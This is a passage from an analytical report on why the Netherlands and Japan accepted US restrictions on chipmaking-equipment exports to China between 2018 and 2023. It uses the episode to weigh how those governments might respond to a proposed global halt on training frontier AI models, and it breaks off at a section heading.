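# Dutch and Japanese acceptance of US chip export controls, and what it predicts about a global AI training halt

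## Chipmaking machines, export licences and the question about a training halt

In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines, which in practice meant sales to China. Companies in the two countries make equipment that Chinese factories could not get anywhere else. The United States had restricted its own exporters three months earlier, on 7 October 2022, and wanted its allies to follow. None of the three governments has published the text. Outsiders know about the understanding from later regulations, press reports citing officials, and inference, which are not equally reliable. The episode also bears on how the Dutch and Japanese governments might respond to a much larger request, which nobody has yet made, to accept a worldwide halt on training the most powerful AI models.

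### What the machines do

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* describes the cycle for a single layer. A deposition machine lays a thin film on the wafer, and a second machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask, a kind of stencil of the circuit, to project a shrunken image of it onto the coating. Another machine develops the image, and an etching machine removes the unwanted material with reactive gases. Inspection machines look for defects and measure how well each layer lines up with the one below. Finishing a wafer takes hundreds of such steps and up to six months.

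ASML, in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines and some inspection equipment. ASM International, a separate Dutch company, makes tools for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time (IO+, *Dutch industry grows thanks to AI and chips despite wars*). The Japanese industry is spread over more firms. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines, and Screen makes machines that clean wafers. Tokyo Electron, the largest of the group, makes deposition and etching tools, as well as machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating. It appears to hold nearly all of the market for these coating and developing machines. The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*, an unsigned web reference, puts its share at 91 per cent.

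American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make up most of the rest. Khan and Flynn (2020) found that the three countries together held over 90 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and that such equipment can account for 80 per cent of the cost of building a fab.

In 2022, China's weakest area in chipmaking equipment was lithography. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a few weeks after the three countries reached their understanding, describes the gap. Dutch and Japanese firms sold more than 99 per cent of the world's main lithography machines in 2019. The leading Chinese maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was over fifteen years behind them in the chips its machines could produce, and its best model was still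 a prototype. A rival could not catch up by copying one company, since the Dutch firm ASML says it has 5,100 suppliers. California Insider's *China Faces Critical Chokepoint in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* reports a later finding that China's share of the lithography market barely changed between 2019 and 2024. But the gap may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced type of machine, with working chips expected between 2028 and 2030.

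### From EUV to older machines

The finest detail a lithography machine can print depends on three quantities, which engineers combine in the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how much light the lens or mirrors gather and focus, and k₁ is a factor that covers everything else in the process. Shorter wavelengths and larger apertures give finer lines, so the machines in use today can be roughly ranked by the wavelength of their light.

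| Type of lithography | Wavelength | In commercial use from |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | late 2010s |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) | 193 nm, through water | mid-2000s |
| Dry argon fluoride DUV | 193 nm | late 1990s |
| Krypton fluoride DUV | 248 nm | late 1980s |
| i-line | 365 nm | mid-1980s or earlier |

An immersion DUV machine uses the same light as the dry machine below it in the table, but a thin layer of water between the lens and wafer raises its aperture to about 1.35. With k₁ at 0.35, the smallest feature it can print is 50 nanometres, compared with about 14 nanometres for an EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it shares the immersion DUV market with Nikon.

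A fab can make finer patterns than an older machine can print in one exposure by exposing the same layer more than once. Engineers call this multiple patterning. Suppose the machine can print lines no closer together than 100 nanometres. The fab prints one set at that spacing, etches it, then prints a second set shifted by 50 nanometres so that the new lines fall in the gaps. The finished layer has lines every 50 nanometres. This takes extra masks and passes through the fab, and any misalignment between exposures ruins chips, so manufacturers who can buy EUV machines use them for their most intricate layers.

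Immersion DUV became the contested category because SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in 2022 without EUV, and the American rules of October 2022 drew their line for processors at 16 nanometres. (Generation names such as "14 nanometre" and "7 nanometre" are now trade labels more than measurements.) Analysts disagree about how far down the table a control must go to hold that line. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis has argued that dry DUV machines, and even some krypton fluoride ones, can also make fine enough patterns with repeated exposure. CSIS granted that this might be true in theory but doubted that anyone could make advanced chips that way in competitive numbers and at a competitive price. Price may matter less to a heavily subsidised fab than CSIS assumes.

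### The legal tools

Suppose a Chinese-owned fab in Shanghai wants to buy an immersion DUV machine called the Lumen from a Dutch company. The machine costs €50 million, uses 193-nanometre light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35.

The Dutch exporter would first check the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree by consensus which military and dual-use goods (those useful to both soldiers and civilians) to control. In early 2023 the list covered lithography machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or with a smallest feature of 45 nanometres or less. The Lumen's wavelength is exactly 193 nanometres. Its smallest feature is the 50 nanometres worked out above, because the list's formula fixes k₁ at 0.35 and leaves out multiple patterning. So the Lumen is not on the list, though any EUV machine would be. Adding it would need the agreement of every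 member, including Russia, which had made clear that it would veto changes. Even in good conditions an addition can take three years, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper of March 2025.

The Dutch government can act alone instead, by putting the Lumen on a national list. The company then needs an export licence, which the government may well grant. In early 2023, outsiders could only guess which law the Dutch would use. CSIS pointed to a European provision on weapons of mass destruction, which fitted Washington's emphasis on Chinese nuclear weapons research. The Dutch regulation published that June cited a different article, on public security. Japan had a comparable power in its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

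A presumption of denial makes a licence requirement close to a ban, because officials refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. The American rules applied this presumption to advanced equipment for Chinese-owned fabs, while officials judged applications for foreign-owned fabs in China case by case. Under such a rule, the Lumen could not go to its Shanghai buyer but might go to a South Korean company's plant elsewhere in China. The Dutch government need never publish such a presumption, so an outsider can know that the Lumen requires a licence without knowing whether anyone has a chance of getting one.

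So far only Dutch officials have had a say. The two remaining tools let American officials claim a say as well, over a machine that never enters the United States.

Under the de minimis threshold, US export law applies to a whole foreign machine if American parts that would themselves need a US licence for China make up more than a set share of its value. For China the threshold is generally 25 per cent. With €6 million of such parts, the Lumen is at 12 per cent and falls below the threshold. With €15 million, it is at 30 per cent, and the Dutch company needs American permission as well as Dutch permission. Washington can set a lower threshold for particular goods, down to zero. The threshold matters in practice because Dutch machines contain significant American parts, such as ASML's light sources, which come from Cymer, a Californian firm it bought in 2013.

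The foreign direct product rule applies regardless of what share of a product's parts is American. It covers goods made abroad that are the direct product of American technology or software, or are made with equipment that is itself such a product. In December 2024 Washington extended it to foreign chipmaking machines containing any chip of US origin, and counted any chip made with American machines as American. CSIS notes that this includes practically every chip in the world. The Lumen has ordinary chips in its control unit, so by this wording it falls under US authority even if its builder removes every other American part. The 2024 version exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, but Washington can withdraw the exemption. Neither ally has a comparable tool to use on American goods.

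### Backfilling

The United States could claim authority over foreign machines, but it still needed other countries' agreement for two reasons. One is that such claims are hard to enforce against an unwilling ally. The other is backfilling, in which one country's firms sell a customer the equipment that another country's firms may no longer sell it.

American firms dominated the markets for several kinds of deposition, etching and inspection machine. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stayed out because development would cost billions and probably win them only a small, unprofitable share. The October 2022 rules threatened to change this by removing the Americans from China. A Japanese or Dutch firm could then have had the whole Chinese market for a product line to itself, used the income to pay for the engineering, and competed with the Americans everywhere else. CSIS estimated that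 China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. These are a think tank's untested judgements, but American officials reasoned the same way. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make "damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe.

Some backfilling happened anyway. A paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) reports that suppliers from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries won new Chinese customers, and more business from existing ones, while the controls restricted American firms. This is weaker evidence of backfilling than it may seem, because a fab that distrusts American suppliers may switch to others even for machines that no rule forbids.

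Washington therefore asked both countries to promise not to backfill and to restrict exports of lithography machines, for which the United States had no comparable product of its own to withhold. The lithography restriction was more expensive because it cost companies sales already in their order books, while the promise cost them sales they had not yet made. The restriction fell hardest on the Dutch company ASML.

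### The size of the two industries

The Dutch chip sector had a turnover of €45.6 billion in 2025 and employed 43,200 people, both roughly double the 2019 figures, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Semiconductor sector in the Netherlands was worth €46 billion in 2025*. These provisional figures cover chip designers and parts suppliers as well as machine builders. ChipNL Competence Centre, an industry body, counts differently. Its *More Than One Success Story* (2026) gives a value of €33.6 billion, including almost €20 billion for equipment, and more than 58,000 jobs.

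ASML accounts for most of the money by any measure. It sold €32.7 billion of machines and services worldwide in 2025, and DutchNews.nl (2026) puts its Dutch workforce at around 20,000. CBS's *Exports to Taiwan up, exports to US and China down* values all Dutch goods exports that year at €655 billion, so ASML's sales were equal to about 5 per cent of them. The trade press sometimes gives much larger figures, such as IO+'s claim that the chip cluster around Eindhoven accounts for more than 12 per cent of Dutch exports. But 12 per cent would be €79 billion, well above the turnover of the entire national chip sector, so that figure must include a good deal besides chips.

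The concentration is clearest in the stock market. On 30 September 2025, ASML made up 16.4 per cent of the AEX, the main Amsterdam share index, according to Euronext's *AEX Index Composition* (2025). With the other two equipment makers, ASM International and BE Semiconductor, which makes machines for bonding chips, the share was just under 20 per cent.

Japan's industry is also large, but it is part of a much bigger economy. Tokyo Electron's worldwide sales were about ¥2.4 trillion in the year to March 2025, equal to a little over 2 per cent of Japan's goods exports and about 0.4 per cent of its national output, while ASML's sales equal nearly 3 per cent of Dutch output. These ratios only compare scale, because sales are not the same as value added. Tokyo Electron was among the most heavily weighted stocks in the Nikkei 225 in 2025, but it was less dominant there than ASML is in Amsterdam.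 Japan had also faced American pressure over chips before. After years of friction over Japanese exports, it made a trade agreement with Washington that LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) holds ultimately responsible for the decline of Japan's own chip industry, whose world share has since fallen below 10 per cent. LeidenAsiaCentre also attributes the decline to Japanese firms' failure to specialise.

### The question about a training halt

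Developers train an AI model by fitting it to enormous amounts of data, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A training halt here means an international agreement to stop training models above a set level of computing power or capability, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. People could still use existing models and train smaller ones. Proposals differ on where to set the level and how to check compliance.

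A training halt could reduce sales for Dutch and Japanese chipmaking-machine companies even if its terms never mentioned lithography, because training is one of the reasons customers buy so many advanced chips. ASML attributes much of its growth in 2025 to demand for AI, and Sterling and Vifflin (2026) reported in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* that the company raised its sales forecast again in July 2026. The export controls took away some of the machine makers' orders from China, but CSIS thought in 2023 that, with luck, they might make up for those orders by selling to fabs elsewhere. Under a global halt, they couldn't make up for lost training demand in other countries, because training would have stopped there too.

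If the Dutch and Japanese governments knowingly put security ahead of the earnings of some of their most valuable companies, their acceptance of the export controls would be good evidence that they are willing to accept a larger restriction. It would be much weaker evidence if they gave way to an ally that could have applied its own law to their exporters, or if they expected other customers to make up the loss.

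## 2018 to January 2023: how Washington obtained agreement

The first Dutch concession concerned a single order from a Chinese customer. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export its most advanced type of machine, and American officials spent the following year trying to stop the delivery. Most of what outsiders know about that effort comes from *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020), a Reuters investigation that relied mainly on unnamed sources. ASML has never named the customer, though press reports identified it as SMIC.

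### The EUV licence

Accounts differ on how many EUV machines were at stake. Alper and colleagues, writing for Reuters, describe one worth $150 million, and WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020) describes one worth about €120 million. Rem Korteweg, a Dutch analyst, gives the number as two in his chapter of *The Post-October 7 World*, a 2023 collection by Allen, Yeon and colleagues. One seems more likely because both accounts from the time give that number, although WorldECR published two weeks after Reuters and may have relied on its story.

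Even two EUV machines would have brought ASML only about $300 million, less than 2 per cent of its $16.5 billion in sales in 2020 (Woo and Yang, 2021, *China Wants a Chip Machine From the Dutch. The U.S. Said No*). The larger loss was any further EUV business in China that might have followed.

American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine, and a Reuters source said its American parts fell below the 25 per cent de minimis threshold. Washington therefore had no legal authority over the delivery and had to persuade the Dutch government to stop it.

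The US government held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. Defence officials from the two countries met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019. Nazak Nikakhtar, then a Commerce Department official, told Woo and Yang that she had presented the request to her Dutch counterparts as "in our mutual national-security interest". They report that Washington lobbied the Dutch because of an estimate that China was at least ten years away from matching ASML's technology.

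Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited The Hague on 3 June 2019. Three people told Reuters that he urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. In public, Pompeo asked allies only not to "endanger our shared security interest" and did not mention chip equipment. On 18 July Rutte went to the White House, where Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with Dutch officials. Rutte reportedly received a classified intelligence report there on what might happen if China acquired the technology. Reuters could not establish whether President Trump raised the sale himself.

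American officials also made a threat, according to a January 2023 article from CEPA, a Washington think tank. A senior official told Dutch diplomats in 2019 that "good allies do not sell this type of equipment to China". The official added that ASML depended on American components and that Washington had the authority to stop exporting them to the Netherlands. The official is unnamed, and nobody has published a document containing the threat.

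The audit had settled that Washington had no say over the finished machine under the 25 per cent rule. But parts shipped from the United States to Veldhoven were still American exports, and officials could restrict them however small their share of the final product. Washington might well have held back from such a ban, because Intel, Samsung and TSMC needed ASML's machines for their own most advanced chips, and a ban would also have hurt the United States and two of its partners. Still, Dutch ministers could decide that one order was not worth the risk even if they thought a ban unlikely.

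The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, four weeks after Pompeo's visit and eighteen days before Rutte's. The intelligence report therefore cannot be why it expired, although it may be partly why the Dutch did not replace it. ASML had applied for a new licence in June. The Dutch authorities normally consider a renewal within eight weeks, but the foreign ministry's public database showed no new licence in that period, and ASML was still waiting in January 2020. A ministry spokeswoman said only that the government had sovereign discretion over such licences and would not discuss individual cases. At this stage the government had not answered the application, though later writers often call this a refusal or a ban.

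China was also lobbying for the sale. De Wijk, an analyst quoted by HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, took Chinese threats of trade measures seriously because Beijing had stopped importing Norwegian salmon after a Chinese dissident won the Nobel Peace Prize. He thought the Americans were making threats too, and recalled that they had threatened sanctions against Dutch companies that laid a pipeline for Russian gas. Members of the Dutch parliament insisted that the Netherlands decided on its own export licences. Het Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch financial newspaper, observed that politicians found it hard to act on such firm statements.

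American politicians have since claimed the outcome as their own. In *Moolenaar Urges US Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), committee chair John Moolenaar credited the first Trump administration with "successfully pressing the Netherlands" to halt EUV shipments. He had a reason to stress the earlier success, because he was asking the second Trump administration to press the Dutch again, but his version agrees with the Reuters account.

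### A justification a year later

The Dutch defence ministry gave its own advice against the sale on 10 October 2020, more than fifteen months after the licence lapsed. Het Financieele Dagblad later obtained a slightly redacted copy through a freedom of information request, and Euronews (2023) reported on it while the government was weighing limits on older machines. The advice is one of the few internal documents from either government that the public can read.

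The ministry advised the foreign ministry not to give ASML a licence to deliver EUV machines to China. It argued that China would use the most advanced chips in its most advanced weapons, and that a NATO member would then be more likely to face such weapons, especially if China sold them to other countries. The ministry also warned of unwanted economic dependence on China. Finally, it noted that the United States, "our most important strategic security partner", had urgently asked the Netherlands not to export the technology.

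The advice shows that Dutch defence officials had their own military concerns about the sale, but not that these concerns were why the government let the licence lapse in 2019. Officials may already have held these views then, or they may have been writing down reasons for a policy the government had adopted under pressure. The ministry also listed the American appeal among its reasons, so its case was not purely Dutch.

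### From EUV to immersion DUV

Because EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list, the Dutch government could keep them out of China by leaving a licence application unanswered. Immersion DUV machines were not on the list, and ASML had been selling them to Chinese fabs, including SMIC, for years. To stop those sales, the government would have to write a new rule. Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* puts ASML's worldwide sales of DUV machines in 2020 at €5.4 billion, including almost €4 billion from the advanced types. ASML relied on this income to fund the development of later machines.

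ASML anticipated the request. In November 2020 it asked American officials to exempt its lithography machines from controls under the US Export Control Reform Act, arguing that DUV had become "trailing edge" technology that firms had long shipped around the world, including to China. According to Korteweg, Dutch policymakers at the time also thought DUV was less sensitive than EUV.

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that the United States work with the Dutch and Japanese governments towards a presumption of denial for both EUV and immersion machines. It wanted to limit China's output of chips at 16 nanometres and below, which it considered the most useful for advanced AI. According to CSIS, the commission expected the policy to work partly by making it harder for Chinese firms to repair or replace equipment they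 already had. Washington was therefore considering limits on servicing (repair, spare parts and software updates) long before the 2023 talks.

Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, visited the Netherlands in June 2022. RANE's *To Slow China's Semiconductor Sector, the U.S. Eyes More Export Bans* (2022) relays a Bloomberg report that he asked Dutch officials to stop ASML from exporting immersion lithography machines to China. The Commerce Department and the Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment. An ASML spokeswoman said that "the discussion is not new" and that nobody had made a decision, according to the Taipei Times (2022).

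In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips with immersion DUV and multiple patterning. Wonho Yeon, who wrote the South Korean chapter of the 2023 collection, regards this as a turning point in American policy. The report made ASML's claim that DUV was "trailing edge" much harder to defend, but it can't have prompted the request, because Graves had already made his visit.

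### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted its own exporters without waiting for the Dutch or the Japanese. The rules separated two groups of chipmaking equipment. American firms now needed a licence to send any of 11 advanced types to any fab in China. For a much longer list of equipment, useful for both old and new chips, they needed a licence only if the fab made chips beyond certain limits:

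- processors at 16 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, the short-term memory in computers, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

SMIC lost access to both groups of equipment for plants making 14-nanometre chips. It could still buy equipment on the longer list for plants making 28-nanometre chips, but not the 11 advanced types. The same limits covered components and expert advice, so a Chinese company could not get around them by buying an American machine in pieces. Soon afterwards, the Commerce Department gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep equipping their factories in China.

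The rules affected Dutch companies from the first day because they also restricted what American citizens and residents could do for Chinese chipmakers. ASML told its staff in the United States to stop serving Chinese customers, according to Newsio (2022). It also moved some repair and maintenance work to China so it could keep servicing machines it had already sold there.

The rules used the foreign direct product rule to bar foreign companies from selling China certain chips made with American technology. Swanson (2023) points out in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology Sent* that this part of the rules did not cover the machines that make chips. Those machines were what Washington most wanted to stop, and Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell them to China in place of American ones.

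Applied Materials and Lam Research soon warned investors that the rules would significantly affect their results, and the American industry complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors were benefiting unfairly. From then on, the industry pressed the administration to bring the Netherlands and Japan into the controls.

### Dutch objections

A bipartisan group of American senators visited the Netherlands on 4 November 2022. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, and Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, followed later that month. They wanted the Dutch to require licences for DUV machines too.

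Liesje Schreinemacher, the foreign trade minister, answered in an interview with the newspaper *NRC* on 18 November: "The Netherlands will not copy the American measures one-to-one" (The Japan Times, 2022). She said the Netherlands would make its own assessment, in consultation with partners such as Japan and the United States. This left room for the Dutch to write their own restrictions.

Micky Adriaansens, the economy minister, was more concerned with the economic consequences. She told the *Financial Times* in December that trade with China gave "a boost to innovation", according to Fortune (2023). CEPA reports that she also wanted something substantial from the United States in return for new restrictions. Volt, a small pro-European party, complained that the October rules served American interests and harmed ASML without adequate compensation.

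ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, argued publicly that the company had already given up EUV sales to China and that American firms had since profited there. He also thought a ban on immersion DUV would do little for security, because the technology had already spread widely and China could already get the chips it needed for military uses. "That train has left the station," he told a Dutch newspaper. By January he was warning that export controls would push China to build its own machines. "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023).

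Wennink's argument about military chips is the weakest of these, because Washington was trying to limit what China could make in the future. His complaint about American competitors was harder to dismiss, since American firms were making the same complaint about ASML. China also provided about 15 per cent of ASML's sales, and CEPA put the possible loss from the new restrictions at up to $1.9 billion. But Amit Harchandani, an analyst at Citi, told Fortune (2023) that a ban on the most advanced DUV machines would not "meaningfully alter" the company's long-term growth, and analysts expected new factories in the United States to make up some of the lost business.

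Meanwhile, on 1 December 2022, the Dutch government published its own three criteria for judging exports of dual-use chip technology. Officials would try to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid unwanted strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The government could cite any of the three to justify a restriction without mentioning the United States. The third could also support an argument against one, because sales to China helped pay for the research that kept ASML ahead.

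### The pressure behind the talks

Washington tried softer approaches before it threatened the Dutch, according to *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion* (van Gerven, 2023), a Dutch trade magazine column that draws on reporting by Politico. American officials first raised the matter in the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating economic policy. That failed because the European Union has no say over its members' national security. The Americans then appealed to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the Dutch would not sign an agreement that singled out China.

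After that, van Gerven argues, the threat of the foreign direct product rule left the Dutch little choice. They could agree and write their own regulation, perhaps with some room for exceptions, or refuse and have Washington block ASML's exports unilaterally. His column relies on another outlet's unnamed sources.

Other accounts support the main claim. An October 2022 Bloomberg article, summarised in Slashdot's *Europe's Most Valuable Tech Company Tries To Avoid the Chip War*, reports that senior American officials said any product containing American components or intellectual property might need Washington's approval. CEPA describes a threat to stop holdouts from selling China equipment with "even the smallest amount" of American technology. The October rules did not cover foreign machines, so Washington would have needed a new regulation to carry out this threat. But it had just written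 a similar regulation for chips, so the Dutch had reason to believe it could write another.

In Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025), Dick Schoof, Rutte's successor as Dutch prime minister, said, "The Biden administration pushed very hard." He added that the two governments were aligned on China policy. His remark is evidence of the pressure but not of the specific threat, which is still supported only by press reports.

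### Japan's quieter route

Japan's negotiations left much less of a public record. The fullest account, Kazuto Suzuki's chapter on Japan in the 2023 collection, covers the talks in a few pages and names none of the officials who took part.

According to Suzuki, the White House told Japan about the October rules several weeks in advance, which was too little time to study their effects. Japanese officials were partly relieved at first, because the rules concerned chips more advanced than any that Japanese factories made, and their limits on individuals applied only to "U.S. persons". The precedent worried them more. Japan had designed its export controls to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the United States was now using export controls to hold back one country's technology.

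Japan had restricted exports in 2019, during a dispute with South Korea. It removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations and made companies apply for individual licences to ship hydrogen fluoride, a chemical used in chipmaking. The official reason was weaknesses in South Korea's own export controls, but Suzuki describes the intent as punitive. South Korean companies responded by producing more of such materials at home. So Japan had recently seen a customer become a competitor after export restrictions, which is what Wennink feared would happen in China.

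The relief ended when American companies began to complain about firms such as Tokyo Electron. Washington urged Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment too, and the Japanese government began working out with industry which products it could agree to restrict. The work was slow and technical because, although officials can define a class of chips by feature size, no single number separates advanced deposition or etching machines from ordinary ones.

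Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs the country's export controls and can change the control list by ministerial ordinance, without a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. The Diet did not take up the matter, and the government settled it through direct talks with industry associations and individual companies. Neither Keidanren, the main business federation, nor the association of chip-equipment makers objected in public. In the Netherlands, by contrast, ministers and ASML's chief executive argued their case in the newspapers.

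Public lobbying is uncommon in Japan, according to Suzuki, so this silence is not evidence of enthusiasm. He writes that the process did not necessarily satisfy the exporters, even though there was general agreement that security required the measures. He also describes both allies as reluctant to restrict private companies for political ends.

Suzuki mentions no American threat against Japan. He notes that Tokyo Electron and its Japanese competitors relied more on their own technology than on American technology, which would have given Washington less leverage over them than over ASML. But Japanese officials could see how widely the United States had just applied the foreign direct product rule to chips, and nobody outside the talks knows whether the Americans raised the rule with them.

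### The meetings of January 2023

President Biden received Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 13 January and Rutte on 17 January, and pressed both for tighter controls. Korteweg infers from the close timing that Biden was trying to arrange a joint agreement. The inference is sensible because Dutch and Japanese companies both feared that foreign competitors would replace them in China, as Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson, and each government would find it easier to agree if it knew the other was about to.

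Rutte said after his meeting that he expected a "good outcome", but he spoke of only "gradual progress", which CEPA took as a sign that the two governments still disagreed. He had begun talks with the French and German governments about a common approach, but Washington did not wait for a European position. He had sought one partly because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, made essential parts for ASML's machines.

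On 27 January Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington. The White House spokesman John Kirby confirmed the talks but declined to say whether there was a deal, according to Fortune (2023). People familiar with the talks told both Swanson and Bloomberg that there was a deal, under which the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China at least some of its immersion machines and Japan would set similar limits on Nikon.

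The agreement was still incomplete. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because they had yet to work out the details, and Swanson expected negotiations to continue while the two governments changed their regulations. The Japanese government was still discussing products with industry, and Suzuki dates the resulting agreement to May 2023. Washington therefore probably obtained only a commitment in principle in January, along with some decisions about lithography.

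### What Washington offered in return

No text of the agreement has been published, so nobody outside the three governments can list what the United States promised. It may have given several side assurances. The evidence that Washington took a particular step is usually stronger than the evidence that it did so to win agreement.

| Possible side assurance | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that it was meant to win agreement |
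|---|---|---|
| The United States restricts its own companies first | Documented | Reported |
| The governments keep the terms secret | Documented | Reported |
| All three countries promise not to backfill | Reported for the Netherlands and Japan only | None for an American promise |
| The United States blacklists the Chinese lithography firm SMEE | Documented | Inferred |
| IBM helps the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus | Documented | Timing only |
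| Help with Ukraine or defence | The talks covered Ukraine | None |

The best-supported assurance is that the United States bore costs first. CSIS gives two reasons why Washington acted alone in October 2022. Chinese companies were rushing to buy equipment before controls arrived, and the administration wanted to show that it would not ask allies to accept costs it had refused itself. The published rules prove that American companies went first, but the only source for the motive is CSIS, which cites no named official.

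Suzuki writes that many Japanese had seen the first Trump administration's tariffs as protection for American jobs in the name of security. Because the October 2022 rules hurt American companies, they seem to have convinced these Japanese that Washington was serious about its concern over China's military.

The Dutch openly wanted secrecy. On the day of the talks, Rutte said it was "questionable" whether any result would become very visible, because the subject was so sensitive. CSIS credits the administration with taking its allies' wish for secrecy seriously, and suggests that all sides hoped to give China less reason to retaliate. That explanation is probably right, but it is an inference. Newspapers reported the agreement within a day, so secrecy could hide only the terms. It also prevents anyone from checking whether there were other promises.

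People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the understanding banned backfilling, but CSIS describes the ban as binding only the Dutch and the Japanese. Both governments would have had reason to want the same promise from the United States, given Wennink's complaint that American firms had gained from ASML's lost EUV sales. Such a promise would have meant little in lithography, because no American company made a comparable machine. It could have mattered more to Tokyo Electron or ASM International, which competed directly with American companies in deposition and etching. There is no published evidence that either government obtained such a promise.

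In December 2022 the Commerce Department put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Its stated reason was that SMEE had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation. The listing made it harder for SMEE to get light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers from abroad, and so to compete with ASML, Nikon and Canon. CSIS thought this was "likely a helpful step" in winning over the Netherlands and Japan. The department did not give that as a reason, and the listing fitted the October rules well enough to need no further explanation.

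The evidence that industrial support served as a side assurance is weaker. Rapidus is a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, and IBM agreed that December to help it develop the technology. The agreement came weeks before Kishida's visit to Washington, but nothing published shows that Washington offered IBM's help in exchange for export controls. Suzuki presents Rapidus as part of Japan's own effort, which started in 2021, to rebuild its chip industry, and the ¥330 billion in subsidies he mentions came from the Japanese government.

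The Dutch do not appear to have received a comparable benefit. In August 2022 Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $52.7 billion, mainly for chip factories and research in the United States. Those factories would need ASML's machines, but ASML could expect the orders whether or not the Dutch government agreed to export controls. In January 2023 CEPA suggested that, to reach a deal, Washington might encourage American chipmakers to make up for ASML's lost Chinese sales, but no such promise has come to light. It is unknown whether Adriaansens got the substantial return she had asked for.

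Ukraine came up at both Washington meetings that involved the Dutch. Biden and Rutte agreed on 17 January to increase support for Ukraine, and Rutte said the Netherlands was considering sending a Patriot air-defence system. Kirby said the talks ten days later covered aid to Ukraine as well as emerging technology. Allies with a war in Europe would have discussed Ukraine in any case, and none of these accounts describes an exchange of military help for export controls. The closest link between chips and defence is in the Dutch defence ministry's advice of 2020. The ministry cited an appeal from the country's main security partner as a reason to withhold EUV machines, but did not mention any US offer in return.

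## 2023: what the Dutch and Japanese rules covered and left out

In the January talks, the Dutch and Japanese governments made a commitment that was not made public. By September both had put it into law. The resulting lists of equipment are public, so the evidence here is much firmer than for the negotiations. However, the lists only determine which exports need a licence, and officials in both countries decide largely in private who gets one.

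### The Dutch letter of 8 March

Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch foreign trade minister, announced the new controls in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). The government would require export licences for the most advanced immersion DUV machines and for some deposition equipment. She called the selection "surgical" and said it would avoid needlessly disrupting supply chains.

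The letter gave essentially the same three aims as the criteria of December 2022: preventing undesirable uses, avoiding strategic dependence and preserving technological leadership. The cabinet had adopted them on 18 December 2020 and informed parliament confidentially the same day, according to the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022). The Dutch therefore had their own policy on chip technology almost two years before the American rules of October 2022. But Washington had already lobbied them over the EUV sale before they adopted it, so the policy is not evidence of what they would have done without American pressure.

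Schreinemacher would have preferred to add the machines to the Wassenaar list and promised to submit proposals, but she told parliament that Russia could block them. The government therefore used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control goods missing from the EU list for reasons of public security or human rights. Under Article 10, other member states can then apply the same controls. None had yet tried this, and Schreinemacher doubted that many would, because few made such machines.

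### The order of 30 June

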